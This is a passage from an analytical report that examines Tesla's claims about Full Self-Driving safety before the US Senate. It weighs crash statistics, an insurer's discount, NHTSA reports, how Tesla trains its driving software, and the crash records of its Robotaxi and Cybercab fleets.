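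The short window makes FSD look better, but 30 seconds is not obviously the right length for a crash rate. NHTSA uses the 30-second window to find possible defects, and a collision half a minute after a driver takes over may have nothing to do with the software. Tesla could show how much the choice of window matters by publishing both counts.

NHTSA's own data could help check the claim, but they appear to be incomplete. The growth rates in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter post critical of the company, imply a federal count of about 350 airbag crashes involving Tesla driver assistance in the first nine months of 2025. Tesla's European dashboard lists 382 major collisions for the first ten months. The federal count should be clearly larger, since it uses the longer pre-crash window and isn't limited to FSD on recent hardware. The discrepancy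 may be partly because Tesla's figure covers an extra month, includes Canada and Mexico, and counts crashes in which only a seat-belt tensioner fired.

Tesla's data can also miss a crash entirely. Its cars send crash reports over a cellular connection, and the most violent collisions can destroy the equipment that sends them. Koopman knows of several fatal crashes for which Tesla says it never received any data. He adds that in a lawsuit over a fatal Autopilot crash, Tesla denied having a crash report that the car had sent. Lost reports bias the comparison with the US average in FSD's favor, because police records don't depend on a working transmitter. They should matter less when comparing Teslas using FSD with Teslas driven manually, which can lose data in the same way.

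The missing reports may be few compared with the hundreds of major collisions Tesla records, but they are likely to include a disproportionate number of deaths. Tesla publishes no fatality rate for FSD. According to Koopman, Tesla says this is because the automatic messages don't record whether anyone died. He finds this unpersuasive because Tesla must report deaths to NHTSA anyway and could sample injury claims from its own insurance business.

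The lack of a fatality rate is a serious gap in the Senate testimony because Moravy introduced the seven-fold figure in a passage about people killed on the roads. Elsewhere, according to Reuters, Tesla says that FSD could save more than 32,000 lives a year, about four-fifths of US road deaths in 2024. Some of the researchers Reuters consulted called this number meaningless because it is based on the assumption that a Tesla on FSD replaces every vehicle in the country, including freight trucks and motorcycles, and that each is at least seven times safer than the vehicle it replaces.

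Reuters asked 11 traffic-safety researchers to review the method, and ten of them described the result as misleading marketing. Tesla did not respond to Reuters's detailed questions. Koopman wrote that FSD might turn out to be more dangerous than driving by hand in comparable conditions, "Or not." He was writing about the November 2025 report, before the European dashboard broke the results down by four types of road. FSD does better on every type of road in the dashboard, which makes it less likely that FSD is more dangerous but doesn't rule it out while the selection effects remain unmeasured.

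### The Lemonade discount

Moravy gave the committee one piece of evidence from outside Tesla. In January 2026 the insurer Lemonade announced that it would cut its per-mile rates for Teslas by about 50 percent while FSD is engaged. Moravy called this "independent validation" and wrote that Lemonade based the decision on data showing that FSD miles are much safer than human-driven ones, not on "projections or theory".

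He did not say whose data they were. An insurer can count its own claims, but only the car records how many miles a customer drove with FSD on. Any rate that changes when the driver engages FSD must rely partly on Tesla's equipment, even if Lemonade supplied the rest of the data. The data may be accurate, but "independent" is too strong a word unless more is known about where they came from.

The discount also fits poorly with the seven-fold claim it was meant to support. Halving the price suggests that Lemonade expects insurance claims per mile to cost about half as much. That two-fold improvement is close to Full Self-Driving's advantage over hand-driven Teslas on the same types of road. The comparison is rough, because an insurance price also covers overheads and repair costs, and an insurer may accept a thin margin to win new customers.

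A discount can show that an insurer is willing to risk money on a belief, which an advertisement doesn't, but it can't show that the software is the reason for fewer crashes. If people use FSD mainly for easy highway miles, which are cheap to insure whoever is driving, a discount makes sense even if FSD prevents no crashes. Lemonade also announced the rate only two weeks before the hearing, so there were few insurance claims yet to test it against.

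Koopman cites figures from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, that show unimpressive results for Teslas on injury and medical claims. The figures cover Teslas in general and don't separate out miles driven with FSD, so they can't be used to confirm or refute Lemonade's estimate.

### The senators' letter to NHTSA

Two Democratic senators took up the Reuters findings within three weeks. In a letter to NHTSA dated 16 June 2026, Markey and Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut wrote that Tesla appeared to have promoted FSD with "misleading and incomplete safety statistics" (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). They cited the airbag mismatch, the age of the cars, the five-second window and the crashes missing from the data when a car's transmitter fails. The letter gives the criticism political support but adds no new analysis, because all four points came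 from Reuters or Koopman.

The senators also asked NHTSA whether it had ever evaluated the seven-fold and ten-fold claims, and whether it had requested the underlying data in any of its investigations. They asked what the agency had concluded about the five-second window and lost telemetry, and why it lets Tesla black out the details of its crash reports. They set a deadline of 6 July for answers.

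Markey and Blumenthal also want the rules changed so that companies must report miles driven, the number of vehicles in service, road types, operating conditions, and the data behind any public safety claim. Currently, a company can comply with the Standing General Order and still advertise a crash rate that outsiders cannot check.

NHTSA said it had received the letter and was reviewing it, according to Claims Journal's *Senators Ask for Review of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data* (2026). No substantive answer appears to have become public since. The agency had already declined to discuss the findings with Reuters in May, and had referred questions about Tesla's safety claims to the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive advertising. The commission also declined to comment, and had brought no enforcement action against Tesla at that point.

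### Tesla's newest figures

Tesla has since raised its claim using the same method. The ratio for major collisions rose from 7.3 in Moravy's testimony to 8.0 in the February update, but Tesla's distance between collisions rose by only 4 percent, from 5.1 to 5.3 million miles. More than half of the increase in the ratio came from a fall in the US average, from 699,000 miles to 660,000. In its annual impact report in July, Tesla reported that the rate of major collisions with driver assistance on was one-eighth of the US average and the rate of minor ones one-seventh, according to *特斯拉发布影响力报告* (于 and 云, 2026).

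The comparison with hand-driven Teslas has hardly changed. *特斯拉公布欧洲FSD最新安全数据* (2026), a Chinese news report published by IT之家 later in July, gave Tesla's latest US figures as 5.5 million miles per major collision with FSD and 2.2 million without it, a ratio of 2.5. For minor collisions, the figures were 1.6 million and 717,000 miles, a ratio of 2.2.

The same article covers Tesla's first results from customers in five European Union countries, where the company claimed that FSD was more than 5.2 times safer than manual driving. European owners had driven about 65 million kilometers with FSD and had six collisions, all off highways. With so few collisions, chance alone could make the ratio much higher or lower. Tesla also claimed that FSD was 8.5 times safer on highways, but the sample included no major collisions there, so that figure cannot be a simple ratio of crash rates.

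Motorhead reported that by late November Tesla was claiming nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers. The newsletter also found that the share of FSD miles driven on non-highway roads had risen from 36 percent in Tesla's November 2025 report to 42 percent in its October 2026 report. Crashes are more frequent per mile on those roads, so the shift would shorten the average distance between collisions even if FSD drove no worse on any type of road.

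Motorhead reports that the distance has shortened in both NHTSA's crash data and Tesla's safety reports, and concludes that the system has become less safe. In the first nine months of 2026, airbag crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance rose 186 percent on city streets, to 414, and 160 percent on highways, to 536. The newsletter argues that crashes have increased faster than miles driven. That may be right, but if the 2025 reports were incomplete, some of the rise could come from better reporting. The counts also can't support its headline's claim that FSD has become less safe than humans, because they include no crash rate for human drivers.

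## From supervised to driverless driving

Even if corrected, Moravy's crash figures come from Teslas with a person behind the wheel, and he was asking Congress to accommodate cars without one. He argued that the taxi software was developed from the supervised product, and concluded that fully autonomous vehicles "will only further" the supervised record. Tesla's accounts of its engineering support the shared origin, but a good record with a driver can't show how well the software would drive alone.

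### How fleet video becomes driving software

Moravy wrote that Tesla was using "real-time data" and over-the-air software updates to keep improving an "end-to-end neural network", a term he did not explain. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, gave a much fuller account in an October 2025 post, which appears in translation in Wallstreetcn's *Tesla's AI Head Reveals for the First Time the Methodology Behind FSD* (2025).

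A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on a huge number of adjustable values. Engineers set those values by training the program on examples instead of writing rules. According to Elluswamy, most other companies divide the driving among separate modules that identify the objects around the car, predict where they will go, and plan a path. Tesla uses a single network that takes in camera images, the car's speed and motion, sound, and navigation maps, and outputs steering and acceleration commands.

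"End-to-end" means that the network covers everything from sensors to controls and is trained as a whole. When it proposes a wrong command, the training program can adjust every part of it, including the parts that process images. In a modular system, engineers must decide in advance what one module passes to the next. Elluswamy gives the example of chickens that want to cross the road and geese that are happy where they are. A label such as "birds" would leave out that difference.

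The drawback is that engineers may struggle to find out why the car did something odd. Elluswamy accepts that debugging can be difficult, but says the network can also produce a three-dimensional model of its surroundings or an explanation in words. Both help engineers, but the explanation may not match the calculation that steered the car.

The route from a customer's car to a new version of the software has roughly five steps:

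1. Tesla selects video. Its cars together produce about 500 years of driving a day, far more than the company can collect, so it filters for clips that are unusual, varied and of good quality.
2. Computers and people label the clips. AIwire (2023) quoted Elluswamy on combining clips from many cars into one reconstruction of a place, with its lanes, curbs and crosswalks, from which algorithms generate labels. Hundreds of employees in Utah also annotate examples of good and bad driving, according to Reuters.
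3. Tesla trains the network on the clips. In the simplest version, the network proposes steering and acceleration for a recorded scene, and the training program adjusts it towards what a good human driver did.
4. Engineers test the result in simulation. A recording can't show what would have happened if the car had steered differently, and Elluswamy warns that a good score on recorded data may not mean better driving. Tesla therefore built a second neural network that generates the camera views that would follow each command. Engineers can use it to rerun an old clip with new software, or to make another car cut in.
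5. Tesla sends the new version to cars over the air, and those cars supply the next round of clips.

Elluswamy considers testing, the fourth step, the hardest, but he also describes training as extremely challenging. He calculates that half a minute of video from seven cameras and the other inputs come to about 2 billion pieces of data, which the network must reduce to two commands. The network can easily learn the wrong cause, such as a feature of the scene that happened to be present when people braked.

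According to Elluswamy, the learning takes place in training, and a car's driving improves when Tesla sends it a better version of the software. The testimony's phrase "real-time data" therefore doesn't mean that a car learns as it drives.

The 6.5 billion miles are also unlikely to be the amount of video that Tesla used. At an average of 30 miles per hour, the fleet's 500 years of driving a day is about 130 million miles, so it would cover 6.5 billion miles in under two months. The figure is much closer to the total distance customers had driven with FSD (Supervised), which passed 8.2 billion miles in February. It probably describes the driving from which Tesla could choose its clips. More driving to learn from may well improve the system, but the mileage doesn't measure how well the system drives.

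### What the driver contributes

Ten of the researchers Reuters consulted objected to the premise of Tesla's safety statistics. FSD (Supervised) isn't autonomous, so Tesla is comparing the average human driver with a human driver who has FSD switched on. A supervised crash happens only when the software makes a dangerous error and the driver fails to correct it, or when something happens that neither could prevent.

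An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose that once every 10,000 miles the software makes an error that will cause a crash unless someone steps in, and that the driver catches 99 percent of these errors. Over a million miles, the software makes 100 such errors, the driver catches 99, and the car crashes once. Without the driver, the car would crash 100 times.

Very different systems can also produce the same supervised record:

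| Hypothetical system | Miles per dangerous error | Errors the driver catches | Miles per crash with a driver | Miles per crash without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 99.9% | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| B | 10,000 | 99% | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| C | 100,000 | 90% | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |

These systems would have the same crash rate with a driver, but C would be a hundred times safer than A as a driverless taxi.

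The same reasoning applies to Moravy's figure of one major collision every 5.1 million miles. Suppose software errors that the driver missed caused all of those collisions. If drivers caught about 86 percent of the software's errors, the software alone would match Tesla's figure for the US average, one every 699,000 miles. If they caught more, it would do worse than that average. At 99 percent, it would have a major collision every 51,000 miles. Tesla also counts crashes that other people cause, many of which would happen with or without a supervising driver. If these made up half the collisions, the break-even point would rise to about 93 percent. The testimony doesn't indicate whether the percentage of errors that drivers catch is above or below these thresholds.

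Drivers using FSD (Supervised) have to catch its errors and also take over when it hands back control. Reuters describes a social-media video in which sunlight reflecting off a passenger's watch blinded one of the cameras and shut FSD down. This is an inconvenience for an attentive driver, but a Level 4 car would have to keep driving or stop safely on its own. Miles driven with FSD (Supervised) provide little evidence of how well the system can do this.

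The taxis and customers' cars also may not run the same software. Elluswamy told investors in October 2026 that the software in the driverless Model Ys and the Cybercab would reach customers with version 15 of FSD, around the second quarter of 2027, according to *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (Lambert, 2026). That implies customers did not yet have it. If so, the supervised crash rate comes from software that is related to the taxi software but not identical to it, which is consistent with Moravy's word "evolution".

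### Interventions and the former employees' accounts

The most useful missing data is how often drivers take over and why. A raw count of interventions would not be enough, since people also take over when the car is slow or picks the wrong lane. Tesla would need to separate those cases from the ones in which a crash was likely, and it seems to have the means to do so. The simulator Elluswamy describes can start from a real clip and generate what follows from a different set of commands, so engineers could use it to estimate whether the car would have crashed if the driver had not intervened. The estimate would only be as good as the simulator.

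Tesla tracks interventions but doesn't publish them. Reuters reports that the company releases only top-line safety claims and keeps the underlying crash data secret. Former employees told Reuters that two large screens in the Utah office showed how many miles FSD drove between interventions. One said the number "would go up and down like the stock market", without consistent improvement. Each update improved some driving behaviors and worsened others.

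Reuters interviewed a former self-driving engineer and nine former data labelers, who annotated the video. They described software that still failed at basic tasks, such as pulling over for emergency vehicles, stopping for school buses and leaving motorcyclists enough room. Some had seen cars fail to brake on freeway off-ramps, and one of those cars hit a concrete wall. Two described clips of FSD failing to avoid construction zones, and one of them said a car had nearly struck workers. Five said that FSD often sped and that engineers treated this as a low priority.

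The clips most relevant to Moravy's inference show near-misses. One team in Palo Alto, informally called the "trauma team", reviewed near-misses of pedestrians. Two people told Reuters they had seen drivers take over at the last second after FSD failed to recognize pedestrians in crosswalks. Tesla's statistics would not count these incidents as collisions because the driver prevented them, but some would probably have been collisions in a driverless car.

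These accounts can't provide a failure rate, because managers chose which clips the labelers saw, and a team set up to study near-misses will see many of them. The sources were anonymous, and Reuters did not view the videos. Seven of the labelers said they wouldn't trust FSD to drive them. Their opinion is some evidence, since they had watched a lot of FSD footage, but people who spend all day looking at failures may overestimate how common they are. If the accounts are accurate, human drivers were correcting dangerous errors, so the supervised record depended at least in part on them.

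### The case for Moravy's inference

Tesla has a reasonable argument that supervised driving is still good preparation for driverless driving. Rare events cause many of the hardest problems, and a company with millions of cars will record more of them than a company with a few thousand. Elluswamy describes a car that braked on a wet road before it was clear that the vehicle ahead might skid, hit the barrier and bounce back into its path. He argues that training on large amounts of selected data produces this kind of anticipation. The general point about rare events is sound, though the example is a single clip chosen by Tesla.

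The human driver can also make the software look worse than it is. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that drivers intervene once every 500 miles but only one intervention in 20 prevents a crash. Counting every intervention as a dangerous error would make the software's error rate look 20 times too high. Removing the driver would also eliminate the crashes that drivers cause by mistake when they grab the wheel, some of which count against FSD because of Tesla's five-second window.

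Improvement between versions is harder to assess. A new version could be much safer than the one behind Moravy's figures, yet the supervised crash rate might barely fall, because drivers who trust the software more may watch the road less. By the same reasoning, a lower supervised crash rate wouldn't prove that the software had improved. Intervention data are therefore more valuable, and Tesla would have an obvious reason to publish them if they showed steady improvement.

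Perhaps the best argument for Tesla is that a taxi doesn't have to drive everywhere. FSD (Supervised) covers all public roads, but Tesla can limit its taxis to streets where it has tested the software heavily and stop the service in bad weather. The software might therefore be ready to drive alone in part of Austin before it is ready to do so across the country. But if Tesla relies on this argument, it gives up much of what Musk had promised about the technology.

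### Mapping and route training before the Austin launch

In January 2025 Musk told investors that Tesla would launch its taxis in Austin that June with a "generalized AI solution" that didn't need "high-precision maps of a locality". He had earlier called Waymo's local approach "quite fragile". He has generally argued that software able to drive on unfamiliar roads can spread to new cities much faster than a system that needs preparation in each one.

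Former employees described extensive preparation that, according to Reuters, began before the Cybercab's unveiling at the Warner Bros. studio lot in October 2024. For weeks, staff tested the prototypes from 6 p.m. until dawn and filmed the exact route, and labelers spent hundreds of hours tagging curbs and road markings in the video. Before the Austin launch, Tesla spent months filming traffic lights, signs and other features of the planned zone. Labelers annotated the video so that the software could handle passenger pickups and emergency vehicles. Three of the employees said the Utah labeling staff doubled to about 300 in the six months before the launch and worked mainly on Austin.

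One of them told Reuters that the routes covered a limited area so that Tesla could train the software extensively on particular maneuvers on particular streets. "You can't get creative outside of that," the person said.

At the hearing, Senator Markey asked whether Tesla restricted its driver-assistance systems to safe, pre-mapped areas. Moravy replied that FSD (Supervised) was available on all public roads but that the fully autonomous service in Austin was "geofenced and mapped to a limited area", according to Molla's *Tesla falls after senators voice skepticism about FSD and lack of lidar*. A geofence is a virtual boundary that the car may not cross.

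"Mapped" could mean only that Tesla drew the boundary on a map. It could also mean that the company filmed the streets for extra training data, which is close to what the employees described, or that the car carries a detailed map and compares it with what its cameras detect, which is roughly what Musk said Tesla didn't need. Neither Moravy's answer nor the Reuters report makes clear whether Tesla's taxis did the last of these, so Musk's statement about high-precision maps may have been literally true. But the broader claim, that the software could simply start work in a new place, is hard to reconcile with months of filming and a doubled labeling staff.

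Extra training on local streets is a sensible precaution, but it weakens Moravy's argument by making Austin a special case. If the taxis drove well there, the local training might be part of the reason, and supervised miles in Ohio would be weaker evidence of how well they drive.

Tesla's position on maps has since shifted again. *Tesla now says it needs its own maps for FSD* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Elluswamy told investors in October that Tesla was building its own maps from fleet data, after a shareholder complained about speed limits, parking and routes. Tesla had announced high-precision maps in 2015, but Musk then spent years calling systems that depend on maps brittle. Lambert argues that Tesla's fleet is now doing the same job as Waymo's cars. This slightly overstates the similarity, because a car can use a map to find a parking space without relying on it to drive safely. Still,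 Tesla has accepted that cameras and a general network don't supply everything the car needs to know.

### The expansion after February 2026

The former employees doubted that Tesla could repeat the Austin preparations widely, and four of Reuters' sources said that scaling up safely could take years. The service looked much as they described it when Reuters published their accounts in late May. City officials counted about 50 Robotaxis in Austin. Tesla had launched unsupervised rides in Dallas and Houston in April, according to its *TSLA Q1 2026 Update* (2026), but reporters who tried them found long waits. On three trips in Dallas, the car left a reporter about 15 minutes' walk from a downtown destination inside the advertised service area.

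Tesla then started unsupervised rides in Miami, Orlando and Tampa in July, and on 3 September it began carrying customers in the Cybercab in Austin. By the end of September its taxis had driven nearly 2 million miles without a driver, about eight times as many as a quarter earlier, according to Tencent News's *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”* (2026). By 19 November the service had added San Antonio and Fort Worth, and the Cybercab was also running in Dallas, according to Kothari's *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas*. The cars in the San Francisco Bay Area still had drivers.

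On 2 December Tesla announced that its taxis had passed 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, noted that the company hadn't made clear whether this included supervised driving or testing before paid rides began. Most of those miles could plausibly have been driverless. Growing from 2 million miles at the end of September to 10 million in early December required an average of about 127,000 miles a day. The fleet was covering roughly 230,000 a day by then, almost three times its pace six weeks earlier, according to IT之家's *特斯拉Robotaxi车队行驶里程突破1000万英里，奥斯汀服务区扩大56%* (2026). The independent Robotaxi Tracker put the fleet at more than 1,300 vehicles. Waymo, which took about ten years to reach its first 10 million autonomous miles, had passed 200 million by August.

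The service area is a less reliable measure of growth. Tesla's Austin zone grew from about 272 square miles earlier in the year to 443 in November and 689 in early December, but IT之家 also reports that enthusiasts had found parts of it where they couldn't book a ride. In October, Tesla enlarged its Houston zone even though it had only 34 cars to serve it, according to *Tesla makes another joke of its Robotaxi geofence expansion* (Lambert, 2026).

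The expansion counts against the most pessimistic reading of the former employees' accounts. Either local preparation was less of a bottleneck than they thought, or Tesla found a cheaper way to do it. The expansion still falls far short of Musk's July 2025 forecast that the service would reach half the US population by the end of 2025. All eight cities with driverless service are in Texas and Florida, where the rules are relatively loose. Tesla had planned to be in Phoenix and Las Vegas by the middle of 2026, but neither was on the November list. Arizona allows commercial driverless service, so a state ban doesn't explain the delay in Phoenix, although Tesla may have been waiting for permits.

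Private owners have waited longer for unsupervised driving. Musk told investors in October 2025 that Tesla had millions of cars that "with a software update become full self-driving cars", according to AlphaStreet's transcript. A year later, Tesla was promising that update for the second quarter of 2027, and only for some cars. Cars with Hardware 3, an older version of Tesla's driving computer, can't support unsupervised driving. Tesla has given them a reduced version of its supervised software, and in October it skipped a shareholder's question about when their owners would learn whether they could get a free upgrade.

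Moravy's inference can now be tested directly against driverless miles, of which there were very few when he testified, but the sample is still small. On Tesla's European dashboard, FSD (Supervised) had about one major collision every 3 million miles on non-highway roads. At that rate, 10 million miles would produce three or four major collisions, so few that chance could easily double or halve the number.

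## The crash record of Tesla's driverless cars

Moravy gave the committee no crash figures for Robotaxi itself, although Tesla had been reporting Robotaxi crashes to NHTSA under the Standing General Order since the summer of 2025. Journalists were already counting the reported crashes.

### The first 14 crashes in Austin

On the day of the hearing, the public count was nine crashes, all between July and November 2025, according to TechSpot. Five more, from December and January, became public two weeks later, and Bloomberg's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026) gave the new total on 17 February. The senators therefore couldn't have asked about all 14 crashes, although all had happened by the time Moravy testified.

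Most of the crashes were minor. The earlier ones listed in Electrek's article *Tesla's own Robotaxi data confirms crash rate 3x worse than humans* include a reversing collision at 6 miles per hour, a collision with a cyclist, a collision with an animal at 27 miles per hour, and a July crash into a fixed object, which caused a minor injury. According to MotorBiscuit, one of the five later crashes was between a city bus and a stopped robotaxi. In two others a robotaxi hit something while reversing in a parking lot, and in the remaining two the cars struck a stationary object at 17 miles per hour and a truck at 4.

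The public data didn't show who was at fault in the 14 crashes, though MotorBiscuit wrote that the robotaxis had "caused" all of them. The robotaxi was standing still in at least one, the bus crash.

All 14 cars apparently had a safety monitor, since the first crash of a driverless Robotaxi in Motorhead's tally happened in May 2026. The count excludes any crashes the monitors prevented. Electrek argued in January that a crash every 55,000 miles, even with a monitor in the car, was "not even close" to good enough for a robotaxi.

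That rate depends on an estimate of the cars' mileage, which Torque News traced to Tesla's results for the fourth quarter of 2025. Fortune (2026) put the total at about 700,000 paid miles through November and 800,000 by mid-January. The mid-January total gives one crash every 57,000 miles. The January estimate of one every 55,000 miles does not confirm this rate, because it was based on nine crashes and only about 500,000 miles. Nine crashes over 700,000 miles would be one every 78,000 miles.

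Paid miles also leave out the miles a taxi drives between customers, while crashes on those trips still count. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes two crashes in Austin in which the cars were under remote control and carried no passengers. The true distance between crashes was therefore probably longer than 57,000 miles.

### Reported incidents and police-reported crashes

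Fortune compared the robotaxis' 14 crashes in 800,000 miles with two benchmarks for human drivers. Tesla's own figure for the US average is one minor collision every 229,000 miles, or three or four over that distance, so the robotaxis crashed about four times as often. A figure based on NHTSA data is one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles, or 1.6 over the same distance, so by that benchmark they crashed more than eight times as often.

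Neither benchmark counts the same crashes as the Standing General Order. Tesla's threshold for a minor collision is a speed change of about 5 miles per hour, so hitting a truck at 4 miles per hour would often not qualify. The police figure leaves out the many crashes that drivers never report, and TechSpot gives one crash every 200,000 miles as a more realistic human rate. The police figure also covers the whole country, including highways, whereas robotaxis mostly use city streets.

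To measure how much the difference in reporting matters, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) study *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) examined the written descriptions of Level 4 crashes that companies had reported to NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2024. It excluded duplicates, events on private property and events that were not really crashes, such as running over small debris. It judged that a reasonable person would or might have reported 22 percent of the remaining 736 crashes to the police. The share was 72 percent for crashes in which one car hit another side-on, but only 7 percent for reversing collisions, which make up at least three of Tesla's 14 crashes.

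Waymo's driverless cars had 372 crashes in about 50 million miles, or 7.4 per million miles. Human drivers in the same cities, away from freeways, had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles. Comparing these rates directly would make Waymo look almost twice as dangerous as people. When researchers counted only the 64 Waymo crashes that might have been reported to the police, Waymo's rate fell to 1.28 per million miles, 68 percent below the human rate.

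A similar range is possible for Tesla's crash rate, depending on how many of its 14 Robotaxi crashes would have been reported to the police. Human drivers in Austin had 3.48 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2024. If all 14 Robotaxi crashes would have been reported, Tesla's rate was 17.5 per million miles, five times the human rate. If only 22 percent would have been, its rate was 3.9, roughly equal to the human rate.

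The true figure is probably somewhere in between. The 22 percent dates from when companies had to report any physical contact. NHTSA introduced a property-damage threshold on 16 June 2025, six days before Tesla opened its service, so Tesla's reports should include fewer trivial contacts. The early data suggest that Robotaxi with a monitor was no safer than an average Austin driver, and perhaps much worse, but "four times" and "eight times" are much too precise.

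### What the redactions concealed

Outsiders could not repeat the IIHS exercise for Tesla at the time of the hearing, because Tesla had asked NHTSA to withhold its crash descriptions. The public could see basic details such as the place, the object hit, the car's movement and any reported injury. Electrek found a notice in place of the descriptions, saying that the text "may contain confidential business information".

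Tesla's descriptions of the crashes became readable in the spring of 2026 and included much that the coded entries had left out. TechCrunch reported on them in *Tesla reveals two Robotaxi crashes involving teleoperators* (2026). The animal that a Robotaxi hit in September 2025 was a dog that ran into the street and then ran away. In another crash that month, a Robotaxi turned left into a parking lot and drove into a metal chain. In at least two others, a Robotaxi clipped its mirrors on other vehicles.

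The two events looked much alike while the text was hidden. A careful human might have hit the dog too, but would probably have seen the chain. Other companies' cars have also had trouble with chains, and Waymo issued a recall in 2025 over a similar weakness.

The written description of a crash can also change how serious the crash appears. NHTSA's data list a Model Y crash in Dallas in September 2026 as a minor injury with hospitalization. According to the description reproduced in The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*, the car drove over a pothole near a work zone at about 29 miles per hour with two riders aboard, one of whom "alleged they sought medical care".

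Companies write these descriptions themselves, so even a readable one gives only the company's account. Companies other than Tesla also withhold information. Teoh and colleagues found redactions in nearly every description they read, across all companies, and a few descriptions were completely redacted. They recommend that NHTSA prohibit complete redaction and require companies to report their mileage by month and place, separating driverless from supervised operation. Of the companies in the study, only Waymo published enough mileage data to calculate a crash rate.

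### Crashes without a monitor

Using NHTSA data, Motorhead counted 43 Robotaxi crashes between July 2025 and September 2026. A monitor was aboard in 19 of them, two of which caused injuries, one requiring hospital treatment. The other 24 cars were driverless, and one of those crashes, apparently the Dallas pothole case, caused an injury that led to hospital treatment. A remote operator was driving in five of the 43 crashes.

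The driverless fleet reported three crashes a month from May to July, nine in August and six in September. Motorhead describes this as a surge and argues that crashes grew faster than miles. The driverless mileage suggests the opposite, because the total grew about eight-fold between the end of June and the end of September:

| Period | Driverless crashes | Driverless miles (approximate) | Miles per crash |
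|---|---|---|---|
| To the end of June 2026 | 6 | 250,000 | 42,000 |
| July to September 2026 | 18 | 1,750,000 | 97,000 |
| Total | 24 | 2,000,000 | 83,000 |

Miles per crash more than doubled between the two periods, but this could be chance because the first had only six crashes. The overall figure is also better than the 57,000 miles per crash from the months with monitors, although that figure used paid miles and this one covers all driverless miles. There is no sign that crashes became much more common when the monitors left.

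Tesla's driverless cars have a somewhat worse record than Waymo's, with 12 reported crashes per million miles against 7.4 for Waymo in the IIHS data. Part of this gap exists because the researchers removed some Waymo crashes, such as those on private property. Restoring them would raise Waymo's rate to perhaps 10. But Waymo's crashes date from the years when any contact counted, so the gap would probably be wider under equal rules.

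Injuries are a better measure than incidents, because companies and police are both more likely to record them. Human drivers in Austin had 1.42 injury crashes per million miles on roads other than freeways. At that rate, they would have about three in 2 million miles, and Motorhead's tally contains one. This is the most favorable comparison available for Tesla's driverless cars, but it is weak evidence, because an average driver would have one injury crash or none over that distance about a fifth of the time. Driverless taxis also spend part of the day with nobody inside who could be hurt, and not all of the cars were in Austin.

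On Tesla's second-quarter earnings call on 22 July 2026, its AI chief said that the unsupervised fleet had driven more than 380,000 miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*, Fox Business). Tesla had reported at least six crashes involving the fleet by then, so the claim's accuracy depends on what "notable" means. If it means crashes with injuries, the claim fits Motorhead's tally, which lists no injuries in driverless crashes before August.

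Tesla's statement is probably accurate, but a fleet no safer than the average driver could easily have produced the same result. Austin's human drivers would average about 0.5 injury crashes over 380,000 miles, so a typical driver would have a better than even chance of having none over that distance.

### The Cybercab's first two months

Tesla opened its Cybercab service in September 2026. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) describes the initial fleet as a small number of cars. By mid-November, NHTSA's data included eight Cybercab crashes. Loynds (2026) reports in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* that four involved driverless cars in Austin and four involved test cars, which have a steering wheel and brake pedal for a human driver. The test cars crashed in Austin, Philadelphia, Tampa and Lehi, Utah.

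The crashes in passenger service were slow. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*, a Turkish summary of the same data, gives a top speed of about 5 miles per hour for the four driverless cars. They appear to match four events that Loynds lists:

- A Cybercab hit a pothole at 5 miles per hour.
- Another car hit a Cybercab in a parking lot.
- Another vehicle ran into the back of a Cybercab in traffic.
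- A Cybercab crossed a sidewalk at 3 miles per hour and drove down the curb.

Only the pothole and the curb point to a possible error by the Tesla software.

More serious collisions happened during the test drives. A Cybercab hit an SUV at 11 miles per hour in Lehi, and injuries are listed as "unknown" for a crash with a passenger car at 53 miles per hour.

Loynds and Webtekno disagree about the injuries. Loynds describes a crash in Austin at 5 miles per hour that caused a minor injury and involved a hospital, but does not make clear whether the car was carrying passengers or on a test. According to Webtekno, both crashes with reported injuries happened at high speed with a test driver. An injury in passenger service would count against the driverless record, whereas one in a test may be due to the driver as much as the software.

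In early October, a picture circulated of a Cybercab in Philadelphia with a door panel torn off in a separate crash. The picture establishes little about what happened. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla Cybercab loses its entire door panel in a Philadelphia crash*, noted that nobody knew who was at fault and that Tesla had no permit to run robotaxis there.

Tesla hasn't published the Cybercab's mileage, so nobody outside the company can calculate a crash rate, though eight crashes in two months sounds alarming for a small fleet. The four test crashes also provide little evidence about the taxi service, because they involved different cars, mostly in other cities, with a human at the controls.

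### The school-zone petition

Crash reports leave out dangerous driving that doesn't cause a crash. In September 2026 someone petitioned NHTSA to investigate whether Robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones, where the limit drops while children are arriving or leaving, and supplied links to three videos. The agency opened a file on 9 October, according to NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), which lists four incident reports, three of them from social media, and no crashes or injuries.

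Members of the public can ask NHTSA to look into a suspected defect, and the agency must then decide whether to grant the request. When it opened the file, the agency had not found a defect or begun a full investigation.

Even so, the allegation of speeding past a school is more informative than another report of a minor collision. The driving software controls the car's speed, and a pedestrian's risk of death rises steeply with that speed. The allegation also fits the accounts of former Tesla employees who told Reuters that FSD often sped. Three videos can't show how often the cars speed past schools, but Tesla could find out by comparing its cars' speed records with school hours.

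NHTSA estimated that the petition covers 1,000 Model Ys and Cybercabs combined. In its September file on how Tesla certified the Cybercab, it used the same number for Cybercabs alone. The two estimates can't both be accurate counts of the fleet at the time, so the figure is best treated as a rough estimate of how many cars a recall might involve.

### Waymo's evidence

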